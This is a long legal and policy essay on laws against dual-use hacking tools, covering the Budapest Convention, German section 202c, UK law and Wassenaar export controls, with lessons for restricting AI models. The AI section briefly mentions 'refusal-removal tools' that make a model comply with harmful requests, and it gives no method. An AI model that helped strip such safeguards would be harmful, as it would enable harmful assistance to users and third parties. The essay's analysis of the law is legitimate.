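# Criminalizing dual-use software tools and lessons for AI model restrictions

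## Why laws target software tools, and the terms needed to read them

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries. Since about 2000, many of them have also made it a crime to make or supply the software that people use to break in. The main international treaty is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2001. Article 6 covers the "misuse of devices". The United Kingdom enacted a similar offence in 2006, and in 2026 it took the same approach to AI models that offenders had altered to produce images of child abuse.

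These laws are hard to write because much of the software they target is dual-use, meaning it has both lawful and criminal uses. For example, a company and a thief can both use a password cracker to find out which of the company's employees chose weak passwords.

### Tool offences and use offences

A use offence punishes a harmful act, such as accessing a computer without authorisation, while a tool offence punishes making, possessing, obtaining or supplying a tool, whether or not anyone uses it to do harm.

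Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains both. Section 1 punishes unauthorised access with up to two years in prison, and section 3 punishes impairing a computer's operation with up to ten, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. Section 3A is the tool offence, with a maximum of two years. Someone who writes a program for breaking into bank servers and offers to sell it to people who break into such servers commits the section 3A offence by making the offer, even if nobody buys or runs the program.

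Where a country has only the use offence, the tool can circulate freely. The UK government described such a gap in its May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. British law already made it a crime to make, possess or distribute AI-generated images of child abuse, but it did not cover the models that offenders had specially trained to generate them. Some offenders were selling these models at a good profit. The Act therefore makes it a crime to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply such a model.

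The same Act closes a similar gap for hardware. Thieves use signal jammers and relays to steal keyless cars. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last, as police get new powers* explained that, before the Act, using these devices for theft was illegal but merely possessing them was not. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists them alongside SIM farms (machines that hold many phone SIM cards at once) as articles the Act bans. These bans show that lawmakers are still adding tool offences, long after the early worries about the internet.

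### What the extra offence is for

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* to the Budapest Convention argues that people who attack computers often need tools, which gives them a strong incentive to acquire them, and that this demand can create a black market in production and distribution. The criminal law should therefore prohibit certain dangerous acts "at the source", before anyone commits the attack. Five years later, the explanatory notes to Britain's *Police and Justice Act 2006*, which inserted section 3A, gave much the same reason, citing a "ready and growing market" in hacking tools and their increasing use in organised crime.

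Laws against tools appeal partly because they let police act earlier. With a use offence alone, police generally have to wait for an attack or an attempt. Some older offences also allow earlier action, such as conspiracy and, in English law, "going equipped" for theft, but they require proof of what the suspect was planning. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), the draft of the 2026 Act, the government made this complaint about car thieves. Jammers were legal to possess, so prosecutors had to prove the holder's motive. London's Metropolitan Police estimates that electronic devices play a part in about 60% of the city's vehicle theft.

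A tool offence also covers suppliers, who may never attack anyone. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's summary of *R v Mudd*, a teenager wrote a program for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with traffic until its real users cannot get through. He sometimes used it himself and also supplied it to paying customers. It was used in 1.7 million attacks on well over half a million internet addresses and domain names. Pursuing the customers would have taken a great many investigations, but they all had the same supplier.

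Attacks are also hard to trace. *Cybersecurity and the Fight against Cybercrime* (Bartoli, 2025) cites a 2024 assessment by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 34% of threats could not be attributed to any person, company or group. Even when investigators know roughly where an attack came from, they may need help from an unwilling foreign government. They also tend to put more urgent cases ahead of small intrusions, which are often early signs of larger ones. A tool offence avoids some of these problems because the prosecutor has to prove what the supplier did and thought, but does not have to reconstruct any particular break-in.

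How much this helps in practice is less certain. A supplier can hide behind a pseudonym or live in an uncooperative country just as easily as an attacker can. Bartoli considers the Budapest Convention's effect on cybersecurity marginal, even though the convention has 76 parties and did a lot to harmonise their laws. Her verdict covers the whole treaty, so it is only indirect evidence about the article on tools. The argument for going after suppliers seems to depend on there being far fewer suppliers than attackers, and on enough of those suppliers living where police can arrest them.

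### The same program in two pairs of hands

The Council of Europe cited a 1929 convention against counterfeiting currency and European rules on restricted-access services, such as pay television, to show that punishing tools was nothing new. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because almost nobody outside a mint or a licensed printer has an honest reason to own plates for printing banknotes. Car-theft devices are similar. The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* says that they have "very few legitimate uses" and that anyone with a valid use should find it easy to demonstrate. A broad ban does little harm to honest people when lawful use is that rare.

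Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, wrote in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* that almost every hacking tool, "from perl to nmap", is dual-use. Perl is a general programming language. Nmap is a scanner that both administrators and intruders use to see what is connected to a network.

Attackers have a reason to prefer legitimate software. Members of Medusa, a ransomware operation, encrypt victims' files and demand payment. A March 2025 advisory on the FBI's IC3 website reported that they used Advanced IP Scanner and SoftPerfect Network Scanner, both legitimate products, to explore networks they had entered. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Medusa's members often use legitimate tools to evade detection, and that they may also use the remote-management software that IT departments use to maintain office computers. A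 law that covers only purpose-built criminal software therefore misses much of what criminals use, but extending it to all the software they use would also cover the ordinary tools of every IT department.

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, distinguishes malware from tools by what their makers intended. Its entry *Tool* defines malware as software intended for malicious purposes, and a tool as software that attackers can use maliciously although its makers did not intend that. One of MITRE's examples of a tool is Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for "red teams", the specialists whom companies hire to test their defences by attacking them. Criminals get it by stealing licences or cracking trial versions. A product that imitates attackers well has to do much of what malware does, so inspecting a program's code will often not reveal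 whether it is malware or a tool under MITRE's definitions.

Distribution is even harder to judge. Clayton asked whether a well-meaning person who runs a website commits an offence if many criminals download a tool from it. British internet companies worried about this while the 2006 law was going through Parliament. In Police Professional's *Cybercrime law could adversely affect security professionals* (2006), Malcolm Hutty of the London Internet Exchange warned that the new wording could prohibit "any form of download tool". *New legislation for IT developers* (Howell, 2006) quoted the Home Office minister Vernon Coaker as saying that people had "rightly" raised concerns about professionals who make and distribute such tools for legitimate testing.

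### The five parts of a tool offence

If the program alone cannot separate the defender from the thief, other words in the law have to do it. Here is a short invented clause:

> A person commits an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, if they make, supply or offer to supply a program designed mainly for gaining unauthorised access to computers and intend someone to use it for that purpose. The offence does not cover supplying the program for tests that the computer's owner has authorised.

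It has five parts.

| Part | What it settles | Words in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which things the law covers | "a program designed mainly for gaining access to computers without authorisation" |
| Forbidden act | What a person must do with the thing | "makes, supplies or offers to supply" |
| Mental element | What the person must have intended, known or believed | "intending that someone use it for that purpose" |
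| Exemptions | Who escapes liability, and on what ground | "tests that the computer's owner has authorised" |
| Penalty | How severely a court may punish | "up to two years in prison" |

Small changes to any of these greatly change what the offence covers. The invented clause uses a purpose test, as the cybercrime treaties and German law do. It covers a program only if someone designed or adapted it for crime. Replacing "designed mainly for" with "capable of" would create a function test, which export controls use. A function test covers a tool based on what it technically does, whatever its maker intended. The clause would then cover every password cracker, although a seller would still be guilty only if they had the criminal intention.

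The forbidden act matters just as much. The clause leaves out possession, so a student who downloads an intrusion program out of curiosity does not break it. If a drafter adds possession, police can arrest someone based on the contents of a laptop. Replacing "intending" with a weaker mental element, such as believing that criminal use is likely, extends the offence to people like Clayton's website owner, who wishes nobody harm but has a fair idea of who is downloading.

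Exemptions differ in form as well as in scope. A drafter can build one into the offence, as here, so that the prosecution has to address it. Or the law can provide a statutory defence, which is a separate ground for acquittal, and may attach a reverse burden, which requires the accused to prove the defence. A reverse burden puts a tester with poor paperwork at much greater risk. The maximum sentence often also determines which investigative powers police may use and whether another country will extradite a suspect.

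The parts of an offence can compensate for one another. Section 3A, one of the computer misuse offences in the 1990 Act, has a very broad object, covering any "article", including "any program or data held in electronic form". That includes nmap, Perl and a text file of passwords. The section also has no written exemption for security testing. The mental element therefore provides nearly all the protection for honest suppliers, so a dispute about a few words there is a dispute about the reach of the whole offence.

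### Terms from AI

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and image generators is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. Many companies keep the file to themselves and let customers use the model only over the internet, where the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and its developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

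Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its old discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. The offenders described in the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* use a similar technique, training off-the-shelf models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child. They differ from the hospital in the data they use and in what they want the model to produce.

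Fine-tuning can produce an adapter instead of a whole new model. An adapter is a small file of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour when someone loads the two together. It does nothing by itself, which could matter in court if a statute refers only to "models" or "programs" that generate something.

Developers also train models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A refusal-removal tool is software made to stop a model from declining harmful requests. Some people want such tools to get harmful help, while researchers want them to learn how well a safeguard holds or what a model could do without it. The hacking-tool offence in the invented clause depends on an existing use offence, unauthorised access. But altering a lawfully downloaded model is generally not a crime, so a drafter who wants to ban refusal-removal tools has to say which later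 crime the ban is meant to prevent.

### Six test items

Six items, three from hacking and three from AI, make useful test cases for any clause of this kind.

- A network scanner, such as nmap, probes a network and lists the machines on it and the services they run.
- A password cracker tries huge numbers of guesses against a file of scrambled passwords until some of them match.
- A remote-access program advertised on a criminal forum lets its buyer control another person's computer from a distance, and the seller pitches it to people who mean to do so secretly.
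- A general fine-tuning library is a package of code with which programmers can further train many different models on whatever data they choose.
- A refusal-removal tool takes a model that declines harmful requests and turns it into one that complies.
- An adapter trained to produce child abuse images is a small file that makes an ordinary image generator produce illegal pictures.

Some of these tools are more closely related than they look. An IT department's remote-management software may do almost everything the remote-access program does, in which case the best evidence against the program's seller is the advertisement. An offender could have used the fine-tuning library to make the adapter, and the library's developers would have had no part in it and probably no way of knowing.

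## Defining a tool by its purpose in the cybercrime treaties and German law

The Budapest Convention uses a purpose test, and the European Union and the United Nations later copied most of its wording. Germany reduced the test to the single word "purpose", and two years later its Constitutional Court had to decide how that word applies to a computer program.

### Article 6 part by part

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's convention requires each country that joins to create a tool offence. The offence covers any device, "including a computer program", designed or adapted "primarily for the purpose of committing" one of four use offences: illegal access, illegal interception, interfering with data and seriously hindering a computer system. It also covers passwords and access codes, but no purpose test applies to them, and they only have to be capable of opening all or part of a computer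 system.

The forbidden acts are production, sale, procurement for use, import, distribution and "otherwise making available". According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, "making available" includes putting a tool online and compiling hyperlinks that help people find such tools. Article 6 also covers possession, although a country may require that a person hold several items before becoming liable, since the number held helps to prove criminal intent.

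The mental element requires that a person act intentionally and "without right", and also intend that someone use the tool to commit one of the four offences. The Explanatory Report calls this second requirement "specific (i.e. direct) intent" and justifies it on the ground that some companies market such devices for legitimate purposes, such as countering attacks. Requiring only general intent would do little to protect these companies, because they sell their products intentionally.

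Article 6(2) rules out liability where the purpose is not to commit an offence, and gives authorised testing and the protection of a computer system as examples. According to the Explanatory Report, the phrase "without right" already implied this exclusion. The report mentions "cracking-devices" that companies design to test the security of their own products.

Article 6(3) lets a country opt out of all of this except the ban on selling, distributing or making available passwords and similar access data. A country could therefore join the convention without any offence that covers hacking software.

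### How the drafters settled on "primarily"

The first public draft accompanied a Council of Europe press release from April, *Crime in Cyberspace* (2000). Its Article 6 was entitled "Illegal Devices". The drafters had not yet chosen the key adverb, so the text gave three options in square brackets, "[specifically] [primarily] [particularly]". The text had no paragraph on testing.

According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters debated at length whether to cover only devices made exclusively or specifically for crime, which would have excluded dual-use tools. They decided that this was too narrow because it could create "insurmountable difficulties of proof" and leave the offence almost unusable. Under the narrower rule, a defendant might only have needed to point to one plausible lawful use.

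The drafters also rejected the opposite approach of covering all devices, including those lawfully made and distributed. Intent alone would then have separated criminals from others who handled the same software, and the drafters noted that the law on counterfeiting money did not work that way either. They compromised on the word "primarily", which, according to the Explanatory Report, should "usually exclude dual-use devices". Some dual-use programs are still covered, because a program written mainly for break-ins can also be useful to a defender.

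Security specialists objected to having a tool offence for software at all, however it was worded. In May 2000, the editorial board of CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, agreed a statement on the draft treaty, with members from 26 of the board's 28 organisations voting for it. The board argued that nobody could reliably distinguish software used in computer crime from software used for defence, and that the two were "often identical". It asked the drafters to delete the clause on devices and rely on the use offences. An email from Snapp (2000), an engineer at the security company CyberSafe, reproduces the final text.

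In October 2000, civil liberties groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned that "Illegal Devices" was too vague. In the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Member Letter on Council of Europe Convention on Cyber-Crime* (2000), they argued that it could become an all-purpose basis for investigating people whose activity was completely lawful, and that it would discourage the development of new security tools. The first concern applies even without a conviction, because police can still seize the computers of a suspect who would win at trial.

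By then the drafters had started to respond. The Council of Europe's *Draft Convention on Cyber-crime* (2000), dated 2 October, still had the three bracketed adverbs, but a footnote recorded industry comments that "cracking-devices" can be used to test security. According to the footnote, the Explanatory Report would treat such testing as "with right", and the prosecution would have to prove that the conduct was unlawful.

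A further version of the *Draft Convention on Cyber-crime* (2000), dated 19 November, changed the article's title to "Misuse of Devices" and adopted the word "primarily". It also moved the assurance about testing into the treaty itself, as Article 6(2), and added the opt-out, still in brackets. The final Explanatory Report's discussion of Article 6 repeats the assurance about testing but omits the promise about the burden of proof.

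The critics got part of what they wanted, though the October footnote suggests that industry had already made the case for testing before the civil liberties letter arrived. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's follow-up, *Member Letter on Council of Europe Convention on Cyber-Crime Version 24.2* (2000), acknowledged that the committee had paid attention to the groups but maintained their opposition. In June 2001, ACLU, EPIC and Privacy International's *Comments on Draft 27 of the Proposed CoE Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) repeated that the earlier concerns "still stand". The groups complained that law enforcement had been included while industry and civil society had not, and that officials had advised them to comment only on optional text and footnotes. The clause that the security specialists had wanted to delete stayed in the text.

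### The EU and UN versions

The EU's Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, requires member states to have a similar offence. Article 7 keeps the phrase "designed or adapted primarily" and the requirement that the person intend the tool to be used in an attack. It covers programs but not hardware, omits possession, and lets member states exclude minor cases.

The directive has no equivalent of Article 6(2), but its preamble deals with testing. It explains that the directive requires direct intent because even a tool particularly suitable for attacks may have been produced for a legitimate purpose.

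Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime closely follows the Budapest Convention, including its paragraph on testing and its opt-out, but adds "obtaining" to the forbidden acts.

| | Budapest Convention, Article 6 | EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | UN Convention, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Devices and programs designed or adapted primarily for listed offences; access data | Programs designed or adapted primarily for listed offences; access data | Devices and programs designed or adapted primarily for listed offences; access data |
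| Possession | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Further intent | That someone use the item for a listed offence | Same | Same |
| Authorised testing | Protected in the article | Discussed in the preamble | Protected in the article |
| Opt-out | Everything except supplying access data | None, but states may exclude minor cases | Everything except supplying access data |

EFF opposed the UN treaty, as it had opposed the Budapest draft. During the negotiations, it argued in a published statement that the text did not sufficiently protect security researchers and others acting in good faith, whether or not their work counted as authorised testing. It called the mental element in the provisions crucial.

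Article 11 already requires an intention to commit an offence, which is a good answer to worries about contract testers and companies that sell scanners.

Neither group intends anyone to break in without permission. The reply works less well for a researcher who examines a system without asking its owner. The convention defines illegal access as intentional access without right, and countries may also require dishonest or criminal intent. Where a country does not, a researcher who plans to probe a stranger's server and then warn the owner is planning an offence, and so has the intention that Article 11 requires. The researcher could still use nmap, because nobody designed it primarily for crime, but using a program written for break-ins would be risky. The Budapest Convention has the same gap, since its Article 2 also makes dishonest intent optional.

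The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Others can sign until 31 December 2026. Signing does not by itself oblige a state to enact Article 11. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and then binds only states that have ratified it.

### Section 202c and the word "purpose"

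Germany enacted its tool offence, section 202c of the Criminal Code, in August 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares the offence of spying on data (section 202a) or intercepting data (section 202b) by making, obtaining, selling, passing on, distributing or otherwise making accessible passwords or other security codes, or "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an act". Other sections extend the offence to preparing data alteration and computer sabotage. The maximum sentence was one year in prison until 2015, when Germany raised it to two years, as the EU directive required.

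The section leaves out much of Article 6, including the word "primarily", the paragraph on authorised testing and any mention of possession. But obtaining a program for oneself is enough to commit the offence, so a download can count. A person escapes punishment by voluntarily abandoning the plan, averting the danger they created, and either destroying the tool or reporting it to the authorities.

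Germany's Constitutional Court later traced the drafting history in *Strafbarkeit des Vorbereitens des Ausspähens und Abfangens von Daten* (2009). The government had explained that the test was a program's "objectified" purpose, and that this would exclude programming languages and ordinary applications. But it added that a tool would qualify even if committing an offence was only one of its objective purposes. Read literally, that could include a good deal of dual-use software.

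The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, thought the offence very broad and asked whether it adequately protected people who used hacking tools to test security. The government replied that dual-use tools fell outside the definition if their functional purpose was not clearly criminal, and that testers were not preparing an offence anyway. After a hearing in March 2007, the Bundestag's legal affairs committee stated that courts should read the section in line with Article 6, so that it covered only programs made primarily for crime. However, the committee recommended passing the bill unchanged, so the word "primarily" appears in its report but not in the Criminal Code.

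Critics doubted that a program has a purpose at all. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that a program's purpose always depends on the situation in which someone uses it. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's association of computer scientists, said that computer science offers no way to define a program's purpose. Several legal scholars concluded that section 202c did cover dual-use tools. Their reading shows that calling purpose "objective" is dangerous, because a court that infers purpose from what a program does well is judging the program by its function.

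In September 2007 the German computing magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against the federal information security agency, the BSI, for making the well-known password cracker John the Ripper available through its website. Prosecutors did not bring charges. Even so, the law was unlikely to reassure small testing companies, since it allowed anyone to make a serious-sounding complaint against the state's own security agency.

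### The Constitutional Court's decision of 2009

Three people brought constitutional complaints against the section. One was a manager at a company that did penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins that clients commission. His staff used dual-use tools and also malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave his students security tools, including nmap, and put them on his home page, where anyone could download them. He assumed that a few students misused the tools, and he had heard of cases. The third was a Linux user who feared that merely installing nmap was a crime.

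On 18 May 2009, three judges of the Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, unanimously refused to accept the complaints for decision. They held that the complaints were inadmissible because the law did not directly affect any of the three complainants. A person can challenge a criminal law without waiting to be prosecuted, but only if the law might cover their conduct on a reading that is not too far-fetched. The judges therefore had to decide what section 202c covered in order to determine whether the complainants had standing.

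The judges began with the word "purpose". Dictionaries connect it with what someone intends to achieve, whereas suitability describes what a thing can do. The Criminal Code's offence on counterfeiting equipment refers to suitability, which suggested that the legislature meant something else by "purpose", and the drafting history supported this reading. The judges concluded that a tool's suitability for crime, even special suitability, is not enough. Punishing someone on that basis would go beyond the wording of the statute, which the German constitution forbids in criminal law.

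A program is covered only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it to commit one of the offences. The judges relied on the words "designed or adapted" in Article 6, which concern how a program came into being.

The developer's intention must also show outwardly. The judges suggested that it could show in the design of the program itself, or in a sales policy or advertising clearly aimed at illegal uses. This requirement allowed them to accommodate the many statements during the drafting that purpose had to be objective. They left the details to the criminal courts.

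The professor and the Linux user had shown only that their tools were suitable for crime, so section 202c did not cover those tools. The judges accepted that the manager's forum malware might well be covered, given where it came from and how people distributed it. But he was not preparing an offence, because his clients had agreed to the tests and access with the owner's consent is not unauthorised. He could lawfully obtain such malware even from a forum whose other users probably had bad intentions. The judges added that he could reduce any remaining risk by carefully documenting his procedures and his clients' permission.

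Most German scholars held that section 202c requires only conditional intent, meaning that a person recognises that criminal use may follow and accepts it. This is a lower standard than the direct intent described in the Explanatory Report. On this view, a tester with entirely lawful aims can commit the offence by passing criminal malware to people who cannot be assumed to be trustworthy. The Bundesverfassungsgericht endorsed the Justice Ministry's example of someone who makes such a program freely available on the internet. Acceptance of criminal use is easier to infer when the supplier does not know who is downloading the program.

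### Applying the test to a password cracker

John the Ripper guesses passwords efficiently and thieves use it, but that does not bring it within section 202c. Its developers present it as a way to find weak passwords, and nothing about its design or marketing clearly indicates a criminal purpose. The complaint against the BSI would therefore fail under the 2009 test, whatever the agency intended. The professor could likewise put the program on his public home page. The judges did not decide whether he had accepted his students' misuse, because that mattered only if the program fell within section 202c.

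Suppose someone modifies the cracker to log in automatically to every account whose password it guesses, then sells it on a criminal forum as a way to steal strangers' email. The modification alone might do little to prove a criminal purpose, since a tester could also want automatic logins, but the modification and the advertisement together probably would prove it. The seller would then be supplying a qualifying program, and the advertisement is also good evidence that he accepts its criminal use.

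A tester who buys this version and runs it only against a consenting client's passwords does not commit the offence. She might commit it if she then uploads the program to a public website so that other defenders can study it. The code and her wish to help defenders are the same in both cases, but the upload lets anyone get the program.

Articles 6, 7 and 11 would treat the ordinary cracker in much the same way, since nobody designed it primarily for crime. They are more lenient towards the tester who uploads the criminal version, because their direct intent requirement should protect her if she merely foresees misuse. But the treaties set minimum standards, so a country can punish more than they require.

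### What the narrow reading leaves uncertain

The 2009 decision addressed the fear that section 202c had banned nmap, but it left the section's wording unchanged, so a developer who reads only the Criminal Code still finds "purpose" undefined. By then, some German developers had already withdrawn tools and websites. Because the court declined to accept the complaint, the decision also lacks the formal binding force of a full judgment, although a criminal court would have difficulty ignoring reasoning that rests on a constitutional ban.

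Purpose can also be hard to prove, because many hacking programs have anonymous authors and no advertising. The judges were willing to infer the purpose of the manager's malware from its source and the way it circulated. That inference makes sense for a program sold on a criminal forum, but researchers also publish code in places that criminals visit. A researcher's demonstration of how to exploit a flaw may look exactly like an attacker's program.

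Open-source programs can have hundreds of contributors with different motives, and anyone can publish a modified copy. Under the decision, the intention behind a modification matters, so a criminal version does not necessarily make the original illegal. The decision does not explain how to treat a single version whose developers wanted both defenders and intruders to use it. The committee's "primarily" suggests weighing the two purposes, while the government's earlier explanation suggested that one criminal purpose was enough.

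The largest gap mostly concerns permission to access a system, rather than the tool. The manager was safe because his clients had given permission. A researcher who finds a flaw in a stranger's system usually has none, and the purpose test does not make the access lawful.

The Modern Solution case shows how German courts treat this situation. Scherschel reports in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case* that a freelance IT consultant was examining software from Modern Solution for one of the company's customers. The program contained an unencrypted database password, the same for every customer, that gave access to the names, addresses and account details of about 700,000 online shoppers. The company was uncooperative when he reported the problem, so he told a blogger. The company then closed the hole and filed a criminal complaint. In October 2021 police searched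 his home and seized his work equipment.

The local court in Jülich refused to hear the case because it found that the data had not been effectively protected. The regional court in Aachen overruled it, and in January 2024 the Jülich court convicted the consultant under section 202a and fined him. It considered the password sufficient protection even though it sat in software anyone could download. The Aachen court dismissed his appeal that November. It said he could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he realised he could see other people's data, but he had taken screenshots. The higher regional court in Cologne upheld the result in July 2025, and on 15 September the Constitutional Court refused his complaint without giving reasons.

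This was a prosecution for access, and section 202c played no part in the conviction. But prosecutors spent much of the trial trying to prove he had used a decompiler, a program that turns software back into something close to readable source code. According to Scherschel, they repeatedly treated having one on a computer as evidence of criminal behaviour, and some judges agreed. A tool can therefore count against its owner even if no purpose test would cover it. If good-faith access is an offence under section 202a, then obtaining a password to gain that access may be an offence under section 202c, which has no purpose test for passwords.

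### German reform in 2026

The government tried to fix this in November 2024 with a draft bill from the Justice Ministry. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2024) acknowledged that computer crime law threatened to deter socially desirable work. Under the draft, access would no longer be unauthorised if a researcher intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone responsible, and the access was necessary to find it. Several other countries have safe harbours for researchers.

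The draft did not change section 202c. The news site heise online explained why in *The new cybercriminal law*. Section 202c requires preparation of another offence, so if good-faith access is no longer an offence, preparing for it is not one either. heise online thought this might be legally correct but that an explicit clarification would help, because misunderstandings about the section were already circulating. The Chaos Computer Club considered the draft insufficient, according to heise online's *CCC*.

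The ministry's argument seems right for a researcher who obtains a tool for her own work. It is less convincing for one who publishes criminal malware for others to analyse. Her own access might be lawful under the draft, but some of the strangers who download the program may not intend to report anything, and her liability would again depend on whether she accepted that.

The governing coalition collapsed the same month, and the bill went no further. The next coalition promised "legal certainty for IT security research" in its agreement. According to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*, the head of the BSI, the agency TecChannel had reported in 2007, called in early 2026 for protecting researchers from prosecution. That June, parliament's lobbying register still included an entry by the industry association Bitkom, *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2025), urging the government to take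 up the reform again.

In August 2026 the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026) published its own proposal, which pointed out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act obliges companies to report vulnerabilities, while German criminal law stops outsiders from doing so responsibly. Rudl (2026), in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, covered the proposal for the news site netzpolitik.org and called the reform overdue. In its lobbying entry, also called *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2026), the association objected specifically to section 202c, saying that researchers find it very hard to prove that their actions are legitimate. Formally, the prosecution still has to prove the offence. But in 2009 the Constitutional Court advised keeping thorough records, and a researcher working without a client has no proof of permission to include in them.

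## Defining a tool by what it does in export controls

Under the treaties and German law, a court may have to work out why someone wrote a program. Export controls mostly avoid that question with a function test. Officials publish a list that describes goods, software and technical information by what they do, and anyone sending a listed item abroad may need a licence.

Controlled tools can still be exported legally. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can approve an application for a licence, and for many sales a standing "licence exception" lets the exporter proceed without applying. The crime is exporting without a licence when the rules require one.

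Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A professor in New Hampshire can therefore export technology to France by explaining it to a French doctoral student.

### The Wassenaar definition of intrusion software

Export controls on hacking software began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and control their export under national law. In December 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers and systems for monitoring internet traffic. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, thought the members mainly wanted to curb the trade in mass surveillance software.

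The entry on hacking tools depends on the term "intrusion software", whose full definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The software must be "specially designed" or modified either to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxes, which confine a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the machine. It must also either extract or change data or make a program depart from its normal running and carry out instructions from outside. A typical exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, does the latter.

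The definition does not refer to crime, harm or the owner's permission. Under the words "specially designed", how the software came about still matters, but the test is whether someone designed it to get past a sandbox, not whether they meant to commit an offence. An exploit that a tester writes for a client therefore meets the definition just as a thief's does.

The definition of intrusion software excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost devices. It would therefore not cover a decompiler like the one German prosecutors cited against the consultant in the Modern Solution case.

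The members did not control intrusion software itself. They controlled what people use to make it, send it and run it.

| Item | Controlled under the 2013 text? |
|---|---|
| An exploit or virus that meets the definition | No |
| A system or program specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | Yes |
| Software specially designed to develop or produce such a system | Yes |
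| Technical information required to develop intrusion software | Yes |

In a remote-access program sold on a criminal forum, the part that hides on the victim's computer and copies files is intrusion software, which the 2013 text does not control. The console the buyer uses to operate it is a listed item. An IT department's remote-management product normally has no need to hide from antivirus software, so the part installed on each computer should not count as intrusion software, and the console should not count as a listed item.

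A password cracker that works on a copied file of scrambled passwords probably falls outside the entry too, because it does not defeat any of the listed countermeasures, though separate controls on code-breaking software may still apply. So a function test does not have to cover every dual-use tool, and which tools it covers depends on which function the drafter picks and how precisely the drafter describes it.

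### The American proposal of May 2015

On 20 May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. Few licence exceptions would have applied, mainly some for work on behalf of the US government. The Bureau promised to look favourably on applications to export to American companies' subsidiaries and commercial partners in friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have decided other applications case by case, taking human rights into account.

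The proposed rule would also have denied export licenses by default for any tool with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides deep in a system to keep control of it, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no fix yet. Applicants would have had to describe how their product worked, and the Bureau could have demanded the relevant source code.

The Bureau knew that the proposal would affect defenders. It said the listed products included penetration testing products, and the controlled information included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It asked companies how many more applications they would have to file, and whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

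### Objections from people who fix software

Google expected to need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licences. Martin and Willis (2015), who worked on export compliance and browser security at the company, wrote that the controls could cover emails, bug-tracking systems, instant messages and some in-person conversations. Google was paying researchers in more than 30 countries to report flaws in its products. It asked for a standing exception so that nobody would need a licence to report a bug to the people who could fix it.

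The Bureau had tried to answer this worry in a set of frequently asked questions, which Bratus quoted in his public comment. A researcher could send exploit code to a foreign company without a licence, because exploits were not on the control list. But explaining how to develop the exploit might require a licence, unless the researcher expected the information to become public.

Bratus replied that the explanation was the valuable part. A company that receives only the code may block that particular attack and leave the underlying flaw in place. Some companies also have good reasons not to publish. Makers of control systems for power stations, for instance, may be unable to update every installation, so they prefer that nobody else learns how the attack works. Under the proposal, a researcher who found a flaw that the company wanted kept private could have sent a less useful report, or applied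 for a licence while the flaw stayed open.

Many of the graduate students Bratus supervised were foreign nationals, so discussing unpublished work with them could have been a deemed export. He could not avoid this risk by publishing everything, because his group had obtained access to "smart grid" equipment only by signing confidentiality agreements.

The Bureau also confirmed that the proposal had no exception for transfers within a company. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies, gave Bratus an example. An American company has bought Canvas, a commercial package of exploits, and an administrator at a foreign subsidiary wants to use it to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. Headquarters would need a licence to send her the package, and attackers could exploit the flaw while she waited.

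Perhaps the most telling objection concerned malware sandboxes, the sealed environments in which antivirus companies run captured malware and exchange messages with it to find out what it does. A sandbox is "specially designed" to communicate with intrusion software, so the text's plain wording made it a listed item, even though its only use is defensive. The Bureau had written that it knew of no defensive products the rule would cover except those for penetration testing, and had invited examples.

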